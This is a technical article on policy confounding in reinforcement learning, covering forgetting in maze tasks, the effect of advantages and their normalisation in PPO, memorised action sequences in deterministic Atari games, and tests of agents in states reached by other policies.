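Here s is 1 after a green signal and 0 after a purple one, and the probability of continuing is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the agent has learned b = −2 and w = 4 from wandering. It then continues with probability 0.88 after green and 0.12 after purple, which is roughly right.

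Once the agent settles, only green runs reach this part of the maze. They end in a reward, so training keeps raising z for s = 1, and each update adds the same amount to b and w. When both have risen by 3, the agent continues with probability 0.9997 after green and 0.73 after purple. It now usually heads for the wrong goal after a purple signal, although no purple run has reached this part since the agent settled. Purple runs would have pushed b back down while the agent was still wandering.

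In this example, the KL divergence between the two cases falls from 1.52 to 0.31, much like the decline Suau and colleagues measured, even though the weight on the signal rises from 4 to 7. A low divergence therefore means that the signal has little influence on the agent's choice, but the network may still use it in its calculations.

The result also depends on how the inputs overlap. If purple were −1 instead of 0, the changes to b and w would cancel out after a purple signal, and the agent would forget nothing. In the real T-Maze network, a green and a purple history with the same locations differ only in the signal, so updates on one probably affect the other strongly. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) gives a similar two-state example, where the agent loses a skill in one state as it learns in the other because the states share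 a parameter.

A nearly settled policy still produces a few corrective examples, but at the error rates in the ε calculation they make up only a small part of the data. Suau adds that, for a given location, a batch may contain only examples that follow one of the two signals. Updates on such a batch can strengthen the usual behaviour too much, which makes the missing examples even rarer.

Experiments on other tasks also link forgetting to narrow data. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) describes agents that could maintain a good policy in Catcher, where they catch falling fruit, but not in Cart-Pole, where they balance a pole on a cart. The proposed reason is that a good Cart-Pole policy stays in a small part of the state space, while the Catcher agent has to keep moving around because the fruit falls from random places. The Delft thesis *Sample efficient deep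 reinforcement learning for control* reports that actor-critic algorithms, such as PPO, are especially sensitive to the loss of variety in actions as exploration declines.

A Cart-Pole agent that forgets how to recover will eventually need to recover, and its training return will then fall. A T-Maze agent can forget what to do in the wrong row and still earn the full return on its usual route, so the forgetting doesn't show up in its training curve.

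The results from Diversion also support forgetting as an explanation. PPO's test return rose and fell there as it did in the T-Maze, even though Diversion has no common cause. Training on too few situations may therefore be enough to produce the failure, even without a confounder. Forgetting remains plausible, but Suau and colleagues did not test it directly, because they did not trace which updates changed the agents' behaviour.

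### A possible link to primacy bias

The T-Maze agent loses something it learned early. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes almost the opposite problem, in which an agent relies too much on its first experiences and cannot learn properly from later ones. In the paper's most extreme experiment, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. It had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

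They also showed that poor data were not the whole problem. They took an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step and gave its replay buffer to a fresh copy of the same agent, which quickly learned to do well. Their remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the buffer.

Suau and colleagues hypothesise that policy confounding is one cause of primacy bias. They suggest that the random policy at the start of training creates spurious correlations, and that the agent forms a rigid representation that it later struggles to change. They offer no experiment to support this, and it does not fit well with their own mazes, where random actions break the link between signal and location. A sample of 100 data points may well contain chance correlations, but a network that learns those is overfitting, and the policy need not have created them.

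In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation that doesn't involve a spurious correlation. They repeated the experiment on a simpler task and found that the network's value estimates grew far too large, even for the situations in its data, which an overfitted network should get right. Their agents could still learn afterwards, but slowly, because they first had to unlearn the inflated values. When the researchers rescaled the network's internal features to a fixed length, the values stayed reasonable and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed.

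## How the advantage function affects what the policy ignores

The mazes show that PPO is vulnerable when its data are narrow. *Breaking Habits*, by Suau, argues that how strongly the algorithm reinforces each action in those data also matters. An agent that learns from advantages should be less likely to ignore information it needs than one that learns from raw Q-values. PPO already uses advantages, so its earlier failures seem to conflict with this argument. Suau hypothesises that most PPO implementations rescale the advantages before each update, which removes the benefit.

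### Same average update, different samples

PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm, which means that it adjusts the policy network's weights in the direction that raises the expected return. That direction is

gradient = average of Q(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s)

where the average runs over the states and actions that occur under the current policy. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s. Each action therefore gets a push in proportion to its Q-value.

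Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the Q-value leaves this average unchanged, as long as b(s) does not depend on the action. Since π × ∇ log π equals ∇π, the subtracted part comes to

Σ π(a|s) × b(s) × ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities in each state always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The usual baseline is the state value V(s), and subtracting it from the Q-value gives the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).

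In practice, the algorithm estimates the average update from a limited batch, so the baseline matters. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between two routes worth 1 and 0.9, and let z be its preference for the better one. With raw Q-values, a trip along the better route raises z by 0.5 and a trip along the worse route lowers it by 0.45 (before multiplying by the learning rate). With a baseline of 0.95, either trip raises z by 0.025. The average change is 0.025 in both cases, but without the baseline a few unlucky choices can make the agent prefer the worse route, which it will then take more often.

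Researchers traditionally use a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline can also affect which action the agent settles on. They gave an agent three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and compared a higher and a lower baseline that produce exactly the same variance. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline ended at the best action, but some runs with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. A low baseline makes most sampled actions look better than expected, so the agent reinforces whatever it happens to do. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour.

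In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) then proved that a state-value baseline keeps the probability of the best action from vanishing, even though the variance is unbounded with or without it. They conclude that the baseline's main effect is to make updates less aggressive. The proofs of failure in both papers are for the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps after unlikely actions. Ordinary policy gradients are less prone to this failure, although Chung and colleagues saw committal behaviour with them too.

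### One minus the probability, times the gap

Suau considers a value estimate computed from a representation Φ that omits some information about the state. The value network then cannot distinguish states in the same equivalence class, so its best estimate, V(Φ(s)), is the average value of those states, weighted by how often the agent visits each. In Suau's analysis, the Q-value still depends on the full state, because the algorithm estimates it from the rewards that actually followed.

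Let p be the probability that the agent is in exactly state s and takes action a, given that it is somewhere in the class. Let Q̃ be the average Q-value of all the other state-action pairs in the class, again weighted by frequency. The class average then splits into two parts:

V(Φ(s)) = p × Q(s,a) + (1 − p) × Q̃

Subtracting this from Q(s,a) gives Suau's theorem:

A(s,a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s,a) − Q̃)

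The factor 1 − p shrinks the advantage of state-action pairs that dominate the agent's experience and barely changes that of rare pairs. The sign of the gap Q(s,a) − Q̃ determines whether the update makes the action more or less likely, and the gap is large when the outcome differs a lot from the alternatives. If Φ is Markov, all states in the class have the same Q-values, and p reduces to the probability of the action itself.

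Suau interprets the factor 1 − p as a correction for spurious correlations, since it reduces the weight of the pairs that the policy has made common. But the identity holds for any number minus an average that includes it, and the derivation doesn't involve causes. Suau acknowledges that the factor would make no difference if updates followed the exact gradient, so the argument depends on what happens in finite batches.

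### Key2Door at location 6

In Suau's version of Key2Door, unlike the earlier one, the agent can observe whether it has the key. The reward for reaching the door is 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01. Location 6 is the last one before the door, so moving right from it has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without, whatever the policy. The table gives the advantages when the representation keeps only the location, for policies that take the best action 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time.

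| Chance of best action | Chance of having the key | Right, with key | Left, with key | Right, no key | Left, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.033 | −0.695 | −0.657 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.055 | −0.960 | −0.456 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.044 | −0.994 | −0.235 |

To check the first entry, take the agent that moves at random. It has the key and moves right on 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of its visits to location 6, so 1 − p is 0.584. The alternatives are:

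- moving left with the key, with probability 0.416 and a Q-value of 0.662
- moving left without the key, with probability 0.084 and a Q-value of 0.038
- moving right without the key, with probability 0.084 and a Q-value of 0

Their weighted average is (0.416 × 0.662 + 0.084 × 0.038 + 0) / 0.584 = 0.477. The advantage is therefore 0.584 × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305, which matches the published value.

Under the 0.9 policy, this advantage is about fifty times smaller. The factor 1 − p falls about sixfold, from 0.584 to 0.10. The gap shrinks about tenfold, from 0.52 to 0.05, because a competent agent that steps left with the key soon turns round and opens the door anyway. Suau emphasises the probability factor, but the narrowing gap contributes more in this example.

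The baseline subtracts 0.695 from all four Q-values in the top row, so moving left without the key gets −0.657 even though it is the correct move. Most of the penalty for moving right without the key therefore reflects the agent's bad position. The two moves still differ by 0.038, as they did with raw Q-values.

The advantage function more clearly changes the effect of the common case, in which the agent has the key. Under the 0.9 policy, if the agent learns from Q-values, every move to the right with the key raises the preference for moving right by 0.1 (the gradient of log π is 0.1 and the Q-value is 1). With advantages, the same move raises it by only 0.0006. Occasional moves to the left would balance the larger Q-value increases on average, but a batch with ten visits to location 6 has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing none. If the network shares weights between the cases with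 and without the key, each batch without a left move also raises the preference for moving right without the key.

This fits the idea that agents forget what they learned earlier. A baseline reduces the random part of the drift, but it cannot stop drift that the exact gradient would produce, because it does not change the average update.

### Training on Q-values and on advantages

To test the argument, Suau trained agents on either Q-values or advantages in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion. The algorithms were PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method without a clipping rule. Suau tested the agents in both versions of each maze and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

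PPO agents that learned from advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three mazes, while those that learned from Q-values did poorly in the test versions. REINFORCE gave similar results, so the difference does not depend on PPO's clipping rule.

Larger batches should help agents that learn from Q-values, since a larger sample is more likely to include the rare cases. They helped in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze. Rarity alone does not easily explain this difference, since the experience agents lack is rarer in Key2Door than in the T-Maze. Suau says only that the batch size needed depends on the environment and may be very large.

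Suau also repeated the input-switching test in all three mazes. In Diversion, agents that learned from Q-values ignored the row after 10,000 steps, while those that learned from advantages kept using it. In Key2Door, the key had more influence on the agents that learned from advantages. In the T-Maze, these agents responded to the signal throughout the maze, not just in the starting cell.

The T-Maze agents that learned from advantages also kept taking various routes without strongly preferring any, which would make location a less reliable substitute for the signal.

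A likely reason is that equally short routes have equal value, so the advantage of choosing one over another is zero and the updates do not favour either. A raw Q-value reinforces whichever route the agent happened to take, which is the committal behaviour Chung and colleagues described. In the T-Maze, advantages may therefore have kept the spurious correlation from forming. This cannot explain the result in Key2Door, which has only one shortest route, so the smaller updates probably matter more there.

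### Does normalisation explain PPO's earlier failures?

Most PPO programs normalise the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, does this by default for each minibatch, the small portion of a batch used in a single update (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*). Suau and colleagues trained their agents with this library and don't list normalisation among the defaults they changed, so it was presumably on when PPO failed.

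Suau tested this by running PPO with and without advantage normalisation. In Key2Door, agents trained with it could not do well in the test version. This is better evidence than a comparison with the earlier paper, whose experiments also used a lower learning rate, a larger step penalty and a hidden key.

Suau's explanation is that normalisation removes the scaling effect of the advantage. This is not quite right within a minibatch, because normalisation divides every advantage by the same number. For example, a minibatch might contain 31 moves to the right with the key, each with an advantage of 0.006, and one without the key, with an advantage of −0.994. Normalisation turns these advantages into about 0.18 and −5.5, so the rare case still has 31 times the weight of a common one.

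The problem is more likely to come from minibatches that contain no rare case, and nearly all minibatches are like this once the agent has settled. Suppose a minibatch consists of ten moves at location 6 with the key, nine to the right and one to the left. The advantage is 0.006 for each move right and −0.044 for the move left before normalisation, and about 0.32 and −2.8 after it. Normalisation therefore makes updates that would have faded as the agent mastered its route more than fifty times as strong, and they keep pushing the agent towards a fixed routine.

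Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, observed the same amplification in a language model. They trained it on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, and the normalised advantages grew as the model approached a perfect score. Without normalisation, the advantages stayed small, and the model did better on competition problems outside the training set. On a dataset of about 40,300 problems, removing normalisation improved results only modestly.

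Normalisation may also hurt by reducing exploration. PPO's objective usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, and normalisation does not rescale this bonus. In Suau's experiments, its coefficient was 0.01. If moving right is worth 0.05 more than moving left, an agent that balances this gap against the bonus will still move left about 0.7 per cent of the time, since the odds are e⁵ to 1. If normalisation multiplies the gap by fifty or more, that probability becomes practically zero. Suau kept the coefficient the same throughout, so the experiments do not separate the two effects.

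Switching normalisation off can also hurt performance. Normalisation, unlike a baseline, changes the exact direction of the gradient, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but it often improves training. In *SeeUPO* (2026), language-model agents averaged 60.80 per cent on two benchmarks with normalisation across the batch and 47.08 per cent without it. A finding in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) may explain why such results differ. Dividing by the standard deviation caused trouble when nearly all rewards were alike, because the divisor was then tiny, but it was harmless when rewards varied more. A maze agent that has settled on one route also receives rewards that are nearly all alike. None of these language-model experiments tested whether an agent could cope after something had pushed it off its usual path.

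### Where the argument may not apply

Suau's analysis assumes discrete states and actions, though Suau expects that it could be extended. It also relies on Q-values that come at least partly from complete runs. If the Q-values came only from a network that ignores the key, then for the agent that moves at random, moving right at location 6 would have a Q-value of 0.832 with or without the key. The advantage of moving right would be 0.832 − 0.695 = 0.137 in both cases, instead of 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it.

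The three mazes were built to expose policy confounding, and each training run took less than five minutes on a laptop. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, and no later work seems to have tested the claim in one. The abstract of *Learning Endogenous Representation in Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Estimation* reports that, also in a toy problem, estimating advantages directly made it easier to learn representations that ignore variables outside the agent's control. This benefit is related, but ignoring those variables is a different goal from keeping a variable the agent needs, such as the key.

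Suau also does not claim that advantages guarantee a causal representation. An advantage can change the weight of an experience only if the agent has that experience. Under the 0.9 policy, the agent moves right without the key on fewer than one in 20,000 visits to location 6, so even an advantage of −0.994 will rarely affect an update.

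## Clocks and memorised action sequences in deterministic environments

An agent's experience is narrowest when all its runs are identical. This happens if the agent always starts in the same state s₀, each action has only one possible result, and the policy always chooses the same action in a given state. If f(s,a) is the state that follows action a in state s, then

s₁ = f(s₀, π(s₀)), s₂ = f(s₁, π(s₁)), and so on.

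The state after t steps therefore depends only on t. An agent that knows how many steps it has taken could choose every action correctly without observing anything else. Engineers call this open-loop control, as opposed to closed-loop control, which responds to what the agent observes.

Anything that changes at every step can serve as the clock, such as a game's timer, a rising score, a scrolling background or a record of the agent's own past actions. A score that stays at 200 for fifty steps is a coarser clock, because it only narrows the time down to those fifty steps.

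### Watch the Time

Suau and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid called Watch the Time, though they ran no experiments on it. The agent walks from a start cell to a goal cell. It earns +1 at the goal and −0.1 for each pink cell it steps on, and it observes its location and the number of steps so far. If the agent moves at random, you need to know its location to predict the reward at step 10. If it always takes the same best route, the step number is enough, because the agent is always in the same cell then.

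The example supports their Proposition 2, which states that a π-minimal representation can contain a variable that appears in no minimal representation. They call such a variable superfluous. Their proof is only a sketch, but one can check the claim for this grid from the definitions:

1. The agent's location and action determine the reward and the next location, so location alone is Markov. The step number alone is not, since different routes lead to different cells in the same number of steps. The only minimal representation is therefore location, and the step number is superfluous.
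2. On the fixed route, the agent visits only one state at each step number. The step number therefore predicts the reward, and its own next value is always one higher, so it is π-Markov.
3. The only smaller representation is the empty one, which would have to predict the same reward at every step. It fails at the goal, so the step number alone is π-minimal.

The correlation between clock and reward has a common cause, the number of steps taken:

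clock reading ← steps taken → location → reward

The arrow from steps to location exists only because the agent follows a fixed route. Setting the clock forward from 3 to 7 would not move the agent or change its reward. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because it concerns representations that keep only some of the minimal variables, and the clock is not a minimal variable. The case still fits the definition of policy confounding, since under other policies the agent could be in cells with different rewards at the same step.

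In the T-Maze, the agent stops using a signal it needs. In Watch the Time, an agent that goes by the clock uses it in place of its location, although the task never requires the clock. The T-Maze habit can be detected by switching the signal and seeing that the agent's actions stay the same when they should change. The clock habit can be detected by changing the clock and seeing that the actions change when they should not. A designer can also force the agent to use its location by hiding the clock, but hiding an input in the T-Maze would not make the agent remember the signal.

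In some games, an agent needs information about time. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) gives the example of Kung Fu Master, where the screen always looks the same after the player has beaten a group of opponents, but the next group varies. An agent therefore needs its history to predict which group comes next.

### Memorised Atari games

The original Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and the standard research software for its games, the Arcade Learning Environment, was also fully deterministic. To show how an algorithm can exploit this, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested one called the Brute in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The Brute builds a tree of every history of actions and observations it has encountered. In a deterministic game, one attempt is enough to learn where a sequence of actions leads, so the Brute replays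 the best sequence found so far and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one.

Their remedy is sticky actions. At each time step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the previously executed action instead of the one the agent just chose. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
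|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Under an earlier evaluation protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. It also beat DQN in two of the five deterministic games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in all five, while DQN's scores hardly changed.

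These results prove that high scores did not require closed-loop play, but they are weaker evidence about whether ordinary agents memorise. The Brute was designed to exploit determinism. The DQN agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them, so their scores do not show how an agent trained without sticky actions would cope when they were introduced. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, gives more direct evidence. Agents evolved to memorise did much worse once the game included mild randomness, while agents trained with some randomness held up better.

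### Timers, scores and clouds

Better evidence that ordinary agents use clocks comes from *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which the player mostly runs right and earns reward for progress, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard with its timer, as well as clouds and background textures.

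Song and colleagues supported this with two experiments. In the first, an agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the training target of 5,000 points. In the second, they blacked out the scoreboard during training, and the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard therefore reduced generalisation somewhat, but most of the gap between training and test reward remained without it.

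The experiments matter because saliency maps are weak evidence on their own. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found that saliency maps could expose agents trained to rely on "hint pixels" added to the screen. But *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) counted 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims were backed by further experiments.

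Atrey and colleagues ran their own test in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where saliency maps often highlighted the score as strongly as the player's character. They changed only the displayed score, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, typically because it died early, so the displayed score affected its play. This is consistent with the agent using the score as a clock, although unfamiliar combinations of score and screen may have disrupted the network in other ways. The saliency maps barely changed, even when the agent played much worse.

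Why would an agent use a clock when it can also see where it is? A simplified version of a linear example by Song and colleagues suggests an answer. Suppose the best action is k × s, where s is a number that describes the state. The agent receives s through two inputs: u, which means the same in every level, and v, whose meaning changes between levels. In the training level both equal s, so the rule

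action = αk × u + (1 − α)k × v

is correct for any α. If v equals −s in a new level, the rule gives (2α − 1)k × s, which is correct only if α = 1. Gradient descent from zero weights adjusts both weights equally, because the inputs are equal, and ends at α = ½. In the new level, the agent's action is then always zero. A network that sees a clock and a location that always change together could divide its weights in much the same way.

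Song and colleagues define observational overfitting as overfitting to features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works. This overlaps with policy confounding but differs from it. In their formal model, the irrelevant features depend on the state and the level, regardless of the policy. Sonic's background roughly fits this model because it scrolls as the character moves. The timer does not fit, because the character could be in the same place at many times, and the timer tracks the character's position only when the agent plays in a regular way. Suau and colleagues treat the policy as the confounder in both cases, which seems right for the timer but doubtful for the background. The Sonic tests also used new levels, so they did not measure out-of-trajectory generalisation.

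Larger networks do not always memorise more. In another test, Song and colleagues gave three image networks only the level-specific features, so the networks could do well only by memorising. The smallest could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and the largest could not memorise even two.

### How much randomness breaks the clock

Strictly, any randomness that changes the agent's state is enough, because the step number then no longer identifies the state with certainty. In practice, the clock's usefulness depends on how often disturbances occur and how long the run is. If each step has a probability q of putting the agent off schedule, and it never gets back on, the clock is still right after n steps with probability

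(1 − q)ⁿ

If each step has an independent probability q = 0.01 of a disturbance, the probability that none has occurred is about 90 per cent after 10 steps and 37 per cent after 100. The disturbance can come from the environment, or from the policy if the agent sometimes acts at random.

A random start is much less effective. A common method is to have the agent do nothing for 0 to 30 steps at the beginning of a game. This gives at most 31 starting states, and the game is still deterministic after that. An agent that recognises its starting state could follow one of 31 memorised sequences. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under this test, and that the initial wait has no effect in Freeway.

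Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game, but they have an effect only when the agent changes its action, so a sequence that holds one button throughout would be unaffected. If the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action at each step, a memorised sequence with ten changes would run exactly as planned about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰).

Even frequent small delays may not matter if the task is forgiving. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a Sonic benchmark that delays each action by one frame, a sixtieth of a second, with probability 0.25. It tests a simple algorithm called JERK, which does not use the screen and increasingly replays the action sequences that have earned the most on average. JERK scored 1,904 on the test levels, more than PPO trained from scratch (1,489) but less than Rainbow (2,749). Nichol and colleagues attribute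 its advantage over PPO to its perfect memory and an exploration strategy suited to the game.

Randomness can also make the step number a less reliable clock while leaving other correlations intact. In Key2Door, occasional random actions delay the agent on its way to the door, so the step number no longer gives its exact location. But the agent still almost never reaches the door without the key, so it can still infer from its location that it has the key. Even overriding 20 per cent of actions at random did not break that link in the earlier experiments. Similarly, a delay in Sonic shifts the timer relative to the character's position, but the background still scrolls with the character.

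*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found the same limit in mazes. The researchers randomly reversed the rewards of some objects but kept each maze's rewards the same whenever it came up again, so agents had to memorise the mazes to score well. Agents could still do this with random starting positions and 25 per cent sticky actions, because the noise varied their routes but didn't change which objects gave positive rewards in each maze.

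### Current testing practice

Researchers have adopted sticky actions widely but not universally. The research framework *Dopamine* (2018) turns them on by default and reports that they usually lower scores but still leave Rainbow ranked above DQN. *First return, then explore* (2020) tested its agent with both sticky actions and random waits at the start, because many papers still used the latter. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) took its main results from games without sticky actions, but average scores were only slightly lower with them.

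According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the current Atari software registers two versions of each game by default, one with 25 per cent sticky actions and one with none. The documentation describes the version without sticky actions as the most popular. A high Atari score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which version they used.

Some robotics tests vary the situation more directly. *PAIR* (2026) evaluates robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with fixed starting states, and, without retraining them, on LIBERO-Plus, which varies seven factors. Changing the robot's starting position or the layout of objects can expose a memorised movement, while changing the lighting or camera angle mainly tests whether the policy can cope with unfamiliar images.

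### When a memorised sequence is good enough

If the deployment environment is as deterministic as the training environment, a memorised action sequence earns as much reward as a closed-loop policy that takes the same actions. It may earn more than a policy that must also handle unexpected events. In Hausknecht and Stone's experiment, the agents trained with randomness did worse than the memorising agents when the game was deterministic.

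The choice then depends on how likely a disturbance is. Suppose a memorised sequence earns 100 on an undisturbed run and 10 on a disturbed one, while a closed-loop policy earns 95 on both. If a share δ of runs is disturbed, the sequence earns 100 − 90δ on average, so it is better when δ is below about 5.6 per cent. But a deterministic training environment gives no information about δ. Machado and colleagues argue that in most problems of interest, an agent can rarely repeat exactly the same states and actions.

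Whether memorisation is a problem in a benchmark also depends on what researchers want to measure. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explains that sticky actions were meant to separate the search for a good trajectory from the search for a robust controller. Both goals are legitimate, and a memorised sequence can achieve the first. It becomes a problem when someone takes its score as evidence that the agent can play the game from other positions.

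## Failures on states that other policies reach

To see how an agent performs off its usual paths, a tester has to place it elsewhere in the same environment and let it continue. Witty and colleagues describe four ways to do this, and a failure means something different in each.

In a human start, a person plays for a while and the agent takes over from a state the person reached, so the state is known to be reachable. People often play for novelty or fun rather than reward, so they get into situations that a trained agent would avoid. The starting state may differ from the agent's usual states in many ways at once, so a failure alone does not show which difference caused it.

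Letting another trained agent act first and then hand over control works the same way and takes less effort. If the other agent would have gone on to do well, the state is recoverable, so a failure can't be blamed on an impossible starting point. However, two agents with similar training may take much the same path, which makes the test too easy.

A tester can also do this without a second player, by letting the agent play normally, making it act at random for a few steps and then giving back control. A short burst of random actions usually leaves the agent near its normal path, so success shows only that it can recover from small deviations. A longer burst takes it further away, but may end the run or leave the agent in a position from which no policy could succeed.

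With a direct edit to the simulator, the tester can move one enemy and leave everything else alone. This gives the clearest evidence about which change caused a failure. However, the edited state may be unreachable. An agent that fails there generalises poorly, but not in the strict out-of-trajectory sense. (Edits can also produce reachable states, as the ice in the Frozen T-Maze did.)

### Amidar with one line segment filled in

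Witty and colleagues tried all four methods on Amidar, the game in which Atrey and colleagues later altered the displayed score. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it crosses each one. The run ends when the player touches one of five enemies. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, so that they could edit it. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, which makes the game deterministic. The agents were DQNs with several later improvements.

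They define a kind of generalisation for each of their three groups of states. Repetition is good performance in the states the agent visits anyway, interpolation is good performance in reachable states it does not visit, and extrapolation is good performance in unreachable ones. "Good performance" means that two conditions hold in every state of the group:

|V̂(s) − V(s)| < δ and V\*(s) − V(s) < β

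Here V̂(s) is the agent's estimate of its return, V(s) is the return it actually gets, and V\*(s) is the best return any policy could get. The thresholds δ and β are small positive numbers. For interpolation and extrapolation, the same conditions apply to the Q-value of every action, so the agent must also correctly judge what would follow a bad move. An ordinary test score measures only the second condition for repetition.

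The first condition is useful because a low reward can result from a bad starting position as well as from a bad policy. If the tester places the agent where an enemy is about to catch it, even a perfect player earns nothing, so an agent that predicts no reward there has evaluated the position correctly.

In their main example, Witty and colleagues filled in a single segment before play began. This brings the agent slightly closer to completing the level, yet the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. In broader tests, they filled one to four segments or started the player in a random place. The agent mostly stood still, and its run often ended before it crossed a single segment. These states are unreachable because a player cannot fill a segment before the first move, so the collapse is a failure of extrapolation.

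To test whether the edits had simply made the game harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each altered version. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77 per cent of the original agent's usual reward, and those trained with random starting places earned 90 per cent, so both versions were quite playable. Agents trained with enemies removed earned only 14 per cent. Removing enemies ought to make the game easier, so the results for that edit are hard to interpret.

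The reachable states came from human starts, handovers between differently trained agents, and bursts of 10 or 20 random actions. Runs from these states generally lasted longer than runs after an edit, and the agent's value estimates had smaller errors. The study's most dramatic results therefore came from the edits, which bear less directly on out-of-trajectory generalisation than the reachable states do.

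The value estimates were always too high in unfamiliar states, whether reachable or not. On the agent's usual path, the errors were small and split about equally between overestimates and underestimates. Across the experiments, larger overestimates were associated with lower rewards.

Witty and colleagues also tested copies of the agent saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions, before its training reward levelled off at around 50 million. The earlier copies scored lower in the ordinary game but performed better in unfamiliar states. This resembles the rise and fall of PPO's test return in the mazes, though the effect here was small.

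Random actions at the start of each training run helped much more. Witty and colleagues trained one agent with 30 random opening actions and another with 50. The agent with 50 did better than the original agent in every condition, and earned almost twice as much reward after human starts and after the edits. When the tester shifted an enemy along its track, this agent earned nearly as much as one trained with shifted enemies. Unlike the random waits in ordinary Atari tests, 50 random moves can take the player to many different parts of the board, with different segments already filled.

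### Handing a running robot to a stranger

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) used simulated robots for a stricter test of reachable states. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, they let one trained agent control a robot for a while, then gave control to a separately trained agent. They call this relay evaluation.

Lan and colleagues use only controllable states, because a robot that is already falling would make the test unfair. A state is controllable if it lies on a high-return trajectory and at least L more steps follow it. Each agent produced 200 trajectories, and they kept the 100 with the highest returns and took five states from each. The new agent passes if it keeps the robot going for L steps and fails if the simulator ends the run because the robot has fallen. L was 500 in their comparison of returns.

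These states closely fit the definition of out-of-trajectory generalisation, because another policy reached each of them from the ordinary start and then did well.

The experiment used 160 agents, ten for each of four algorithms on each of four robots. Two of the algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, are off-policy and use a replay buffer. The other two are PPO and a version of PPO with extra training against disturbed observations. The table gives failure rates in per cent for SAC and PPO. An agent's "own states" are from the middle of its own good runs, and "others' states" are from agents trained with the same algorithm but a different random seed.

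| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, others' states | PPO, own states | PPO, others' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92 | 38.0 | 3.91 | 81.6 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.78 | 26.9 | 0.00 | 70.1 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.37 | 32.6 | 0.85 | 56.5 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.63 | 2.7 | 1.03 | 3.5 |

The 3.9 per cent for Humanoid is the rate at which PPO agents failed when they resumed from their own mid-run states, although the abstract attributes it to "regular testing". This is a better baseline than ordinary runs because the agent takes over a moving robot in both columns. Humanoid SAC agents failed 0.62 per cent of the time from the ordinary start.

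Results vary widely around the averages. For SAC on Humanoid, the mean is 38.0 and the standard deviation is 33.9 percentage points, so some agents must have coped far better than others.

Snapshots of the robots suggest why Humanoid agents fail after a handover. Each agent keeps its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, and different agents settle on different postures. The new agent therefore has to move the body from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling. Lan and colleagues also plotted states from six Humanoid agents on a two-dimensional map that places similar states close together. The six sets barely overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm.

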